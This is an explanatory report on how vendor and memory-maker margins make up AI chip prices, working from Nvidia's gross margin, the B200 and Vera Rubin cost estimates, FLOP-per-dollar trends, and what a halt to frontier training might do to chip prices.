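# Vendor margins and what a fall in demand would do to AI chip prices

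## What does the price of an AI chip measure, and why would a training halt change it?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots and most other modern AI. Nearly all of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each such multiplication breaks up into many small, independent ones. A conventional processor does a few of these at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images for games, does thousands at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes GPUs as the de facto standard for AI work. The American company Nvidia sells most of them. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are rival chips built more narrowly for AI.

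Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, the developer feeds a model vast amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The largest training runs, at the leading companies, are called frontier training. Inference is running a finished model for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both use much the same hardware.

Buyers pay several times what AI chips cost to make. Part of the price covers silicon, memory and assembly, and much of the rest is profit. This split matters for forecasting how cheap computing will become, especially if governments or companies stop frontier training because they judge more powerful models too dangerous to build for now. Orders for chips might fall, and profits with them. Chips of existing designs could then become much cheaper just as work on better designs slowed.

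### Who makes an AI chip

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms to make them. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the foundries Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung produce the silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the finished products.

Three components determine how many AI chips the industry can make. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware, tracks who uses them. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the dies and feeds them data fast enough to keep them busy. Advanced packaging joins dies and memory stacks into one module; TSMC calls its process CoWoS.

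A module is of little use until a server builder combines it with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Cloud companies buy the servers, put them in data centres and rent them out by the hour. A firm that trains a model may therefore pay a cloud company, which paid a server builder, which paid Nvidia, which paid TSMC and the memory makers. Each seller adds its own margin. Google and Amazon have a shorter chain because they design chips mainly for their own data centres.

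If demand for AI chips fell, chips would keep arriving for months because production starts well before delivery. Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before. Nvidia reports lead times that have sometimes exceeded a year, and it cannot cancel some of its orders. Suppliers also differ in how much they depend on AI. Epoch estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A foundry that loses AI orders can sell wafers to makers of phones and PCs, while HBM makers have few other buyers.

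### FLOP per dollar

People usually measure the cost of computing in FLOP per dollar, also called price-performance. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) defines hardware price-performance as the function that converts an investment in dollars into a number of operations. In the simplest case, the function multiplies the investment by the FLOP per dollar, so a developer who spends $100 million at 10^18 FLOP per dollar can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

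Measures of performance per dollar can use different kinds of price. Many published series use the purchase price and don't account for how long the chip will run. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, divides a GPU's operations per second by its inflation-adjusted price. To convert that figure into total operations per dollar, one has to assume a lifetime for the chip. A renter pays by the hour and doesn't need that assumption, but the rent also covers the building, the electricity and the owner's profit.

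Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, shows how much the measures differ. It performs up to about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers.

- Epoch AI puts its purchase price in 2025 at $26,000. Over five years of continuous use that comes to $0.59 an hour.
- The yearly cost of a whole data centre takes in servers, networking, buildings, power, staff and the cost of capital. Epoch AI cites $10.8 million per megawatt from an earlier model based on H100 servers. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which works out at roughly $1.57 an hour for each chip.
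- Rents are higher still. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists an average of $2.82 an hour for January 2026, from an index in which the big clouds weigh most.

| What the dollar pays for | Cost of one H100 for an hour | FLOP per dollar at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| The chip module, over five years | $0.59 | 6.1 × 10^18 |
| A share of a whole data centre | $1.57 | 2.3 × 10^18 |
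| Rent from a cloud | $2.82 | 1.3 × 10^18 |

Real workloads reach only part of the peak speed, which lowers all three values. The same chip looks almost five times as cheap on the first measure as on the last.

The middle figure depends on how long the hardware lasts. For a newer data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, Epoch's model gives a yearly cost of $8.5 billion, but about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. A halt could lower this yearly cost even if chip prices stayed the same, because owners have less reason to scrap old chips when no better ones are coming.

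The measures also change at different rates. The SemiAnalysis rental index for the H100 was $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023. By January 2026, rent had fallen enough to multiply FLOP per rental dollar by about 2.3, although the chip itself had not changed. Epoch's estimate of the chip's purchase price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised FLOP per purchase dollar by only 15%. Epoch also assigns most other chips a single price for their whole time on sale, so its series would miss a sudden price cut on them. Rents are therefore the first place to look for the effects of a halt.

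### Price, cost and margin

Gross margin is the share of the selling price that remains after the cost of making the product. Nvidia includes wafers, memory, packaging, assembly, testing, warranties, tariffs and shipping in that cost. It counts research and development separately and has to pay for it out of gross profit. When Epoch AI estimates the manufacturing cost of a single chip, it counts only dies, memory, packaging, units lost to defects and a few auxiliary parts.

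Write p for the price, c for the cost of making one unit and m for the gross margin. The definition is

m = (p − c) / p

and solving it for the price gives

p = c / (1 − m).

Now let F be the amount of arithmetic the chip can do. FLOP per dollar is F / p, and putting in the expression for p yields

F / p = (F / c) × (1 − m).

A chip's FLOP per dollar equals its FLOP per dollar of manufacturing cost multiplied by one minus the seller's margin. The first factor depends on engineering and suppliers' prices, and the second depends on how much the seller can charge above manufacturing cost.

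A chip that costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000 has a margin of 75%. That is realistic, since Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a margin of 74.8% for the whole company. At that price, a buyer gets a quarter of the computing that the same money would buy at cost. If the margin fell to 50%, the price would drop to $20,000 and FLOP per dollar would double. If the margin fell to zero, FLOP per dollar would be four times its original level. With unit cost unchanged, it could rise further only if the seller took a loss on each chip.

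The relation is not linear, and a small cut in margin has a larger effect when the margin is high. A cut from 75% to 70% lowers the price to about $33,300 and raises FLOP per dollar by 20%, while a cut from 30% to 25% would raise it by 7%.

The identity also explains part of the gap between vendors in Epoch's price-performance data, where Google's TPU v6e scores nearly six times as high as the H100. Some of the gap is engineering, but Epoch also prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay and Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. If Nvidia's price included a 75% margin and Google's included none, two equally good chips that cost the same to make would differ fourfold in price-performance. Google's partners do take a margin, so the distortion is smaller than that, and Epoch acknowledges that its method favors in-house chips. Nvidia's unit cost c also includes its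 suppliers' profits, such as a memory maker's.

When chip prices fall, the cost of a whole data centre falls by a smaller percentage, because chips are only part of that cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion goes on things other than computing hardware. Cutting the margin on a chip from 75% to 50% halves its price, by the identity above. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on the financial site Investing.com, reports a calculation by the broker Bernstein that with chip margins of around 50%, the same capital would pay for nearly 19% more racks of servers. The price of computing would therefore fall by much less than half.

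Sellers can charge such margins for two reasons. Part of the margin, the market-power margin, exists because buyers lack a good substitute. Another part, the scarcity margin, exists only because buyers currently want more chips than the industry can make. Nvidia states in its annual report that its prices generally do not follow short-term changes in its costs, which fits a price set by what customers will pay. Weaker demand would end a shortage but would not, on its own, give buyers an alternative to Nvidia.

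### What a halt would change

A training halt here means a stop to frontier training runs, whether by law, agreement or choice, while people may go on using existing models. It could affect FLOP per dollar in two opposing ways, which are easy to confuse because both concern the same number.

The first is a one-time jump in FLOP per dollar, which would happen if margins shrank and every existing design became cheaper at once. The second is a change in the growth rate of FLOP per dollar, which comes mostly from new designs. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It was almost flat until the middle of 2024, then rose quickly as buyers switched to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Over a longer period, from the mid-2000s to 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre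 GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Buyers got more per dollar because performance rose faster than prices, whereas a halt would give them more per dollar by lowering the price of the same chip.

Chip vendors pay for new designs out of their margins. Nvidia spent $18.5 billion on research and development in its fiscal year 2026 and aims to release a new architecture every year. A fall in demand deep enough to squeeze its margins would reduce both the money it has to develop the next chip and the profit it could expect from selling it.

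If the price of the example chip fell from $40,000 to $20,000, computing power per dollar would double, which is worth 1.7 years of progress at the recent rate. If chip design then stood still, buyers would be better off than on the old trend for 1.7 years and worse off after that. If design only slowed, they would stay ahead for longer. The timing also matters for the purpose of the halt, because developers could use computing power that became affordable during the halt as soon as it ended. This is called a compute overhang, and a large one could let developers quickly make up some of the lost time.

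All this assumes that a training halt would reduce demand for chips, which the definition of a halt does not guarantee. Owners could switch their training chips to inference, and if users wanted more inference than the existing chips could supply, orders for new chips might not fall much. But the switched chips would meet some of the demand that new chips would otherwise have met, and companies that had ordered hardware because they expected much better models might cancel more than the share of orders meant for training.

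Demand for a chip can also collapse without a training halt. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier export rules. Demand for the H20 shrank, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments. Frontier training continued, and Nvidia's total revenue for that fiscal year rose by 65%.

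## How much of the price is profit, and who receives it?

Nvidia reports a gross margin for the whole company but doesn't publish what each chip costs to make, so outsiders have to estimate that from the parts. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares the estimated cost of the B200, a Blackwell-generation chip, with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000, which gives a margin of around 80%.

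### Inside the B200 estimate

The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each. TSMC makes them on 12-inch wafers, and Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia pays $17,000 per wafer. By a standard approximation, about 65 dies of this size fit on a wafer. Epoch's central assumption is that 60% work and the rest are lost to defects. That leaves 39 good dies at roughly $440 each, so a pair costs just under $900.

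Memory costs more than three times as much as the dies. The chip carries 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory before the current HBM4. At about $15 a gigabyte, that memory costs $2,900.

TSMC doesn't publish a price for packaging one chip, so Epoch estimates one from TSMC's revenue. It assumes that CoWoS brings in 70–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging revenue. Nvidia uses 63–70% of CoWoS capacity, and Epoch raises that share by up to 30% because Nvidia's packages are probably more complex than most. Dividing the resulting revenue by 4.5 to 5.0 million Blackwell chips gives about $1,100 per chip.

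Some packages fail their final test, and nobody can recover the dies and memory inside them, so their cost is added to that of the working chips. Dies and memory together cost $3,800, so if 80% of packages pass, the cost per working chip is $3,800 / 0.8 = $4,750, or $950 more. Epoch lets the pass rate vary between 65% and 95%, so the cost of failed packages is the least certain item, with a range of $420 to $1,700 and a central value of about $1,000. The remaining $500 or so pays for power delivery hardware, a circuit board, assembly and testing.

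| Item | Cost | Share of a $35,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | $2,900 | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 3% |
| Dies and memory lost in packaging | $1,000 | 3% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 3% |
| Other parts, assembly and testing | $500 | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $28,600 | 82% |

Epoch estimates the total cost of a chip with a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for each uncertain input from a set range, adds up the cost of one chip, and repeats this many times. The range for memory, for example, is $14 to $17 a gigabyte, with values near $15 most likely. The resulting spread of costs shows how far errors in the inputs could shift the total.

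The margin is not very sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. If a B200 cost $8,000 to make instead of $6,400, the margin at a price of $35,000 would still be 77%. Uncertainty about the selling price matters about as much. At a cost of $6,400, the margin is 79% if the chip sells for $30,000 and 84% if it sells for $40,000.

Epoch's estimate leaves out research, software, networking and data-centre infrastructure. Research and software costs don't rise when Nvidia makes one more chip, so they wouldn't stop it from cutting prices sharply in a slump. The estimate also covers only a bare chip module, while Nvidia earns most of its Blackwell revenue from larger assemblies, probably at lower margins.

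### The B200 at newer memory prices

Memory has become much more expensive since Epoch chose its inputs. A rise in its price affects the B200 twice, because failed packages waste memory too. Each extra dollar per gigabyte adds $192 to the memory bill and, if 80% of packages pass, $240 to the cost of a working chip. With h for the price of memory in dollars per gigabyte, the cost of the module is roughly

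c = 6,400 + 240 × (h − 15).

Some forecasts for h are high. Zafar, in *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*, reports that Bernstein expects the price of HBM4 to triple to $53 a gigabyte in 2027, which implies a starting price of about $18. The B200 uses the older HBM3E, which may well stay cheaper, so $53 is best read as a high case.

| Memory price per gigabyte | Memory bill | Cost of a B200 | Margin at $35,000 |
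|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (Epoch's central value) | $2,900 | $6,400 | 82% |
| $18 (where Bernstein's tripling starts) | $3,500 | $7,100 | 80% |
| $30 (twice Epoch's value) | $5,800 | $10,000 | 71% |
| $53 (Bernstein's forecast for HBM4) | $10,200 | $15,500 | 56% |

In the last row, memory, including what is lost in packaging, makes up more than four fifths of the manufacturing cost. To keep an 82% margin at that cost, Nvidia would have to charge about $85,000 for a chip it used to sell for $35,000.

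### Blackwell Ultra and Vera Rubin

Blackwell Ultra is an upgraded Blackwell chip with 288 gigabytes of HBM3E. Epoch assumes that the chip's packaging costs 25–40% more than the B200's. With that premium and Epoch's other inputs unchanged, one module costs about $8,500 to make, of which $4,300 is memory. This is a rough figure that extends the B200 estimate and uses the old memory price.

Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in volume in August 2026. Its basic unit, the Superchip, joins two Rubin GPUs to one Vera CPU, a conventional processor. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Pushes Memory Costs Higher* relays an estimate that a Superchip costs $38,902, of which memory accounts for $24,297, or 62%. The GPUs have 576 gigabytes of HBM4, and the CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes of a cheaper type, LPDDR5X. Even if the whole $24,297 went on HBM4, that would be about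 $42 a gigabyte, so the estimate must use a lower price than Bernstein's for 2027.

The estimate fits reasonably well with Epoch's. It puts the cost at about 2.1 times that of the previous generation, which implies the older Superchip cost $18,500. Two Blackwell Ultra modules at $8,500 each come to $17,000, and the older Superchip also had a CPU with its own memory.

Tom's Hardware reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates prices of $55,000 per Rubin GPU and $5,000 per Vera CPU for the largest cloud companies. At those prices, a Superchip would sell for $115,000 and Nvidia's margin on it would be 66%, well below the 82% on a B200. This calculation assumes that the two prices include all the memory. If customers pay for the CPU's memory separately, the true margin is higher.

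Nvidia's main Vera Rubin product is a rack of 36 Superchips. Morgan Stanley puts its price at about $7.8 million, against about $4 million for a Blackwell Ultra rack. PC Gamer notes that cloud companies pay these prices and that Nvidia's own costs are lower. Memory accounts for $2.0 million of the price, 435% more than in the older rack, and its share of the price has grown from 9% to 26% (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*). Memory therefore explains about $1.6 million of the $3.8 million increase, which is less than half.

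According to TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, the broker GF Securities estimates that the rack's parts cost Nvidia $2.1 million, with memory making up around 29% of that. That leaves 73% of Morgan Stanley's price for Nvidia and any firm between it and the cloud company.

The estimates differ more on memory than on the total margin. GF's figures imply about $0.6 million of memory per rack, the Superchip estimate implies almost $0.9 million, and Morgan Stanley has $2.0 million. Morgan Stanley's figure is the highest partly because it uses the prices customers pay, and it also seems to include flash storage. GF also reportedly expects Nvidia to put less memory in each rack, since Nvidia would like to keep memory near 20% of its costs. If so, buyers will bear part of the price rise by getting a less capable machine.

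### Nvidia's company-wide margin

For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%. Out of every $100 that customers paid, about $25 covered the cost of the products and $8 covered operating expenses, including research. The other $67 was operating profit, so most of the price was profit even after counting research as a cost.

The company-wide margin is lower than the 82% on a B200 mainly because Nvidia's servers and racks also contain networking equipment, circuit boards, cooling and other components that probably have lower margins. If modules with an 82% margin accounted for 60% of revenue, everything else would need an average margin of 64% to produce the reported company-wide figure. The 60% share is hypothetical, but the example shows that both margins can be right.

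Smaller reasons are that the company counts more kinds of cost than Epoch does and that its accounts reflect recent memory prices. Chip-level margins also vary by generation. *Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) puts the H100's margin above 85%.

The company-wide figure is the better guide for buyers of complete racks because it averages over everything in them. The chip-level figure better shows how far Nvidia could cut the price of a GPU before losing money on it.

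### A lower margin with higher prices

Nvidia has told investors to expect a lower margin. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (August 2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further in the next year. She forecast a gross margin of 74% for the quarter to October and a low of 71–72% for the quarter to January 2027. She expected the margin to settle at 72–73% in fiscal year 2028, which starts around the end of January 2027, as price increases took effect. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* (Moriarty, 2026) reports how Huang, the chief executive, described the change.

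Analysts had expected a margin of 74.77% for the October quarter, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Supply Commitments Soar to $279B as Memory Costs Surge* (2026). The result, 74.8%, matched their forecast and beat Nvidia's own. But Nvidia forecast a fall to 71–72% for the January quarter, according to the November results reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. On the November call, management attributed the October result to the mix of products and repeated its forecast of 72–73% for fiscal 2028, according to a translated transcript in 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). Management said it was confident in its pricing but didn't rule out adjusting prices in response to competition.

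If prices stay the same, a fall in margin from 74.8% to 71.5% means the products cost 13% more to make. Nvidia absorbs that increase for a quarter or two and then raises prices. Street Signal (2026), an investment newsletter, mentions reports that many AI servers shipping in early 2027 will cost over 15% more, though this is thin evidence for the size of the increase. If prices rose 15% and the margin recovered from 71.5% to 72.5%, unit costs would have risen another 11%. Buyers would get 13% less computing per dollar, even though Nvidia's margin would be lower than it was in October.

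A falling margin does not always make chips cheaper. In the identity F / p = (F / c) × (1 − m), the second factor rises when the margin m falls, but here m falls because the cost c is rising, which lowers the first factor. FLOP per dollar improves only if the seller cuts its price, which a fall in demand might cause.

Gross profit can also rise when the margin falls. Kress said that Nvidia's potential revenue from each gigawatt of data centre had risen from $25 billion with Blackwell to $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Gross profit per gigawatt would be about $19 billion for Blackwell at a 75% margin and $29 billion for Vera Rubin at 72.5%. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt at about $60 billion. If a customer bought everything it could from Nvidia, almost half of what it spent on the data centre would be Nvidia's gross profit.

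Kress also argued that the AI boom caused much of the memory shortage. If she is right, weaker demand for AI chips would reduce memory prices as well as Nvidia's pricing power.

### Memory makers, TSMC, server builders and clouds

Part of what Nvidia spends on manufacturing is profit for its suppliers. SK Hynix, one of the three makers of HBM, is the extreme case. For the third quarter of 2026 it reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62.8 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, an operating margin of 80% (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Operating margin is a stricter measure than gross margin because it also deducts research and overheads. SK Hynix's operating margin is now higher than Nvidia's, which was 67%.

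Nam also reports that revenue grew 328% in a year and operating profit 632%, so the operating margin a year earlier must have been about 47%. If unit costs stayed constant, prices would have to rise to about 2.7 times their earlier level to lift the margin from 47% to 80%. Both margins cover the whole company, including ordinary server memory and solid-state drives, so HBM alone may have earned more or less than the company average. Samsung and Micron sell into the same shortage, so their memory margins have presumably widened too.

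SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Its long-term agreements with 14 major customers cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, argues that memory is moving away from its usual cycle of boom and bust, at least for now. Depending on their terms, these agreements could delay a fall in memory prices after demand drops.

TSMC's margin adds little to the price of a GPU. Epoch estimates that Nvidia pays TSMC $900 for dies and $1,100 for packaging, or about 6% of a $35,000 price. Even if all of that were profit, buyers would gain little from pushing TSMC to lower its prices.

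Server builders also have little margin to cut. 3DTested expects their margins on Vera Rubin racks to be tight, as Nvidia moves closer to shipping complete systems itself.

Cloud companies that rent out GPUs are in a better position. Huang called their margins "fantastic" on the August call, though he has an interest in saying so because he sells them their chips. Rents are stronger evidence. On the November call, Kress said customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. Rents for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip, had risen by more than 60% since its launch. The owners had already bought these chips, so most of the extra rent is profit. That profit could disappear even if Nvidia's prices stayed the same.

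Nvidia collects some of this rental profit through an arrangement that Kress described in August. It guarantees a smaller cloud company a minimum revenue on part of a data centre, which helps the company to borrow. In return, Nvidia receives a share of the rental revenue above that minimum. While rents are high, it earns money from both the sale of the chips and their rental. In a slump, it would have to cover any shortfall below the minimum.

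Combining the Superchip estimate with SK Hynix's margin gives a rough idea of how Nvidia and its memory suppliers divide the profit. On a price of $115,000, Nvidia's gross profit is about $76,000, or 66%. If all the memory earned an operating margin of 80%, memory makers would receive another $19,000, or 17% of the price. For a B200 at $35,000 and the old memory price, Nvidia's gross profit is 82% of the price, and a memory margin of 47% would give memory makers about another 4%.

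The combined share is similar for both products, at 83% for the newer one and 86% for the older one, but more of it now goes to memory makers. These sums mix estimates from several analysts with a company-wide average, so the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. A good part of the increase in Nvidia's costs as a share of the price is a supplier's profit, so looking only at Nvidia's margin would overstate how much more of the price goes to true production costs.

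### What lower margins would do to FLOP per dollar

If Nvidia's unit cost stays the same and its margin falls from 75% to m, FLOP per dollar rises by a factor of (1 − m) / 0.25. Cheaper memory would lower the unit cost as well. Write s for memory's share of Nvidia's unit cost, k for the memory makers' present margin and k′ for a lower one. If the memory makers' own unit costs don't change, the price of memory falls to (1 − k) / (1 − k′) of its old level, and Nvidia's unit cost falls to

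1 − s + s × (1 − k) / (1 − k′)

of its old level. In the Superchip estimate s is 0.62. With k at 0.80, a return to last year's 0.47 would reduce Nvidia's unit cost to 0.61 of what it was. Dividing 1 by 0.61 gives a gain in FLOP per dollar of about 1.6 times, provided that Nvidia keeps its percentage margin.

The table extends the earlier example of a $40,000 chip with a unit cost of $10,000. All gains are multiples of today's FLOP per dollar.

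| Nvidia's gross margin | Price at today's unit cost | Gain from Nvidia's margin alone | Gain if memory makers' margin also falls to 47% | Gain if memory makers' margin also falls to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $40,000 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 60% | $25,000 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% | $20,000 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| 0% | $10,000 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

The zero-margin row is a limit, not a forecast, because Nvidia would have no money left for research. A margin between 50% and 75% seems more plausible.

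The memory columns depend heavily on s, memory's share of the parts cost. GF estimates that share at 29% for a complete rack, which reduces the gain from 1.6 times to 1.2 times at a memory margin of 47%, and from 2.0 times to 1.3 times at a margin of zero. The larger values apply to the Superchip alone, and the smaller ones to a complete rack.

Someone building an entire data centre would gain even less. On Huang's figures, $40 billion of the $60 billion per gigawatt goes to Nvidia. If Nvidia cut its margin from 75% to 60%, the total would fall to $45 billion, so the same money would buy 1.3 times as much computing. At a 50% margin it would buy 1.5 times as much, and at zero, twice as much. These gains are larger than the 19% Bernstein calculated for a 50% margin, probably in part because the $40 billion includes processors and networking as well as GPUs.

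The size of all the memory gains also depends on Nvidia passing on its savings in proportion, which it might not do. In the example, if memory margins returned to 47%, Nvidia would save about $3,900 on a chip that costs $10,000 to make. If it cut its price by exactly that amount, the chip would sell for $36,100 and buyers would gain 11%, compared with 63% if Nvidia kept the same percentage margin. If it left the price at $40,000, buyers would gain nothing and Nvidia's margin would rise to 85%. How much buyers gained from a fall in memory prices would depend on whether they had alternatives to Nvidia's chips.

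## Have rising margins hidden part of the progress in FLOP per dollar?

FLOP per dollar has grown quickly for years. Over the same period, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from 56% in fiscal 2016 to about 75% now. While the margin is rising, FLOP per dollar of price grows more slowly than FLOP per dollar of manufacturing cost. Buyers would receive the rest of the improvement if the margin returned to its old level.

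### The measured trend

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. They found launch prices for 68 of them, from $1,300 to $55,000. They fitted exponential growth curves both to all the GPUs and to a subset of 18 containing only each year's fastest.

Launch prices of the fastest GPUs rose 22.7% a year, or about 40-fold over 18 years. Across all GPUs, they rose 14.8% a year. Performance grew faster than price, but how much faster depends on the kind of performance.

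| What a dollar of launch price buys (all GPUs) | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| 64-bit arithmetic, on GPUs with few 64-bit units | 4.9% | 14.4 years |
| Memory capacity | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

The fastest GPUs improved slightly less per dollar. Their 16-bit performance grew 68.7% a year, or about 37% a year per dollar after dividing by the growth in their prices.

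The last two rows matter for any workload that spends much of its time moving data between memory and processor. For such work, FLOP per dollar overstates how much cheaper computing has become.

Epoch AI's newer estimate of 49% a year covers only 2023 to 2025, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, so a new design raises the average only as buyers switch to it. Average performance per dollar rose 23% from 2023 to 2024 and 91% from 2024 to 2025. With jumps of that size, a trend fitted to three years of data depends heavily on when those years begin and end.

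Older estimates of annual growth are lower. In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that GPU price-performance doubled every 2.46 years for all GPUs and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning, or grew about 33% and 40% a year. Studies of all GPUs or of gaming cards tend to miss tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication circuits that Nvidia added to its data-centre GPUs in 2017.

### Inflation, number formats and launch prices

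Some of the gap between 41% and 49% comes from inflation. Del Sozzo and colleagues don't adjust for it, while Epoch AI adjusts for consumer prices. Without that adjustment, Epoch's rate is 45%. If inflation averaged 2.5% a year from 2007 to 2025, the 40.8% for 16-bit arithmetic would become about 44% in constant dollars.

Number formats make a bigger difference. A chip can process more numbers at once if each has fewer bits, and halving the bits usually doubles the speed. AI models tolerate the loss of precision. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's founder, counts these gains in full. In one version, AI performance rises 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. But the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of about four. Another factor of two comes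 from sparsity, a shortcut that works only when half the numbers are zero. Without these two factors, the gain is about 130-fold, or 84% a year, compared with the 138% that Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate for Huang's law.

The 16-bit trend has a similar, smaller problem. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs had no 16-bit hardware until 2016, so the study uses their 32-bit speed for the earlier years. Part of the 40.8% is therefore a one-time gain from adding special circuits. The study also casts doubt on whether the trend will continue at this rate, because many of the improvements came from short-term measures such as narrower number formats and putting several dies in one chip.

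Epoch AI tries to adjust for differences in number width by multiplying a chip's speed by the width of its numbers, so a chip scores no higher if halving the width only doubles its speed. On this measure, the GB300, a Blackwell Ultra product, has about 200 times the performance of the P100. It costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so it delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar. That is an improvement of 49% a year over nine years, the same as Epoch's rate for 2023 to 2025.

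Even this comparison depends on the number format. The B300, which is nearly the same chip, scores higher because it runs 4-bit arithmetic about three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, instead of the usual two. On 16-bit numbers alone, it is about 118 times as fast as the P100. It costs 5.5 times as much, so a dollar buys about 22 times as much computing power, and the growth rate drops to 41% a year.

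Launch prices are uncertain. Nvidia usually gives no official retail price for its best data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own deals. Launch prices also don't reflect later price changes, whether from a shortage or a collapse in demand.

### Nvidia's margin since fiscal 2016

Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2016 is mostly calendar 2015. NVIDIA (2016) reported revenue of $5.01 billion and a gross margin of 56.1% for that year. A year later, NVIDIA (2017) reported a record quarterly gross margin of 60.0%. NVIDIA (2026) reported gross margins of 75.0% for fiscal 2025 and 71.1% for fiscal 2026.

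| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2015 | 55.5% |
| Fiscal 2016 | 56.1% |
| Last quarter of fiscal 2017 | 60.0% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 75.0% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 71.1% |
| First half of fiscal 2027 | 75.0% |
| Third quarter of fiscal 2027 | 74.8% |

The figure for the first half of fiscal 2027 comes from NVIDIA's adjusted accounts, which showed a margin 0.2 percentage points higher than its standard accounts in fiscal 2026.

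The margin dipped in fiscal 2026 partly because of a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 chips. Without the charge, it would have been about two points higher, at 73.2%. The fiscal 2027 margin will probably be a little below 75%. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the last quarter, as Xinhua reports, at a margin of 71–72%. Combined with the first three quarters, that gives 73.9% for the year.

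### The trend with the margin removed

If Nvidia's margin had stayed at its fiscal 2016 level of 56.1% instead of rising to 75%, its customers would now get 0.439 / 0.25 = 1.76 times as many FLOP per dollar, assuming the same chips at the same unit cost. Spread over ten years, the rising margin slowed growth in FLOP per dollar by 5.8% a year.

That rate depends on the end year chosen. It is 6.5% a year over the nine years to fiscal 2025. Ending in fiscal 2026, when the margin was lower, gives a factor of 1.52, or 4.3% a year. Ending in fiscal 2027, using the projected margin, gives a factor of 1.68, or 4.8% a year.

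Buyers got 37 times as much performance per dollar from the GB300 as from the P100, or 5.2 doublings. With the margin removed, the gain is 37 × 1.76 = 65 times, or 6.0 doublings, so the higher margin accounts for a difference of 0.8 doublings. Removing it also raises the growth rate from 49% to 59% a year.

Rising margins also explain only part of the 5.5-fold increase in price. If they raised the price by a factor of 1.76, the cost of making the chip must have risen by a factor of 3.1, which accounts for most of the increase. That is plausible, because the GB300 has two large dies and far more high-bandwidth memory than the P100.

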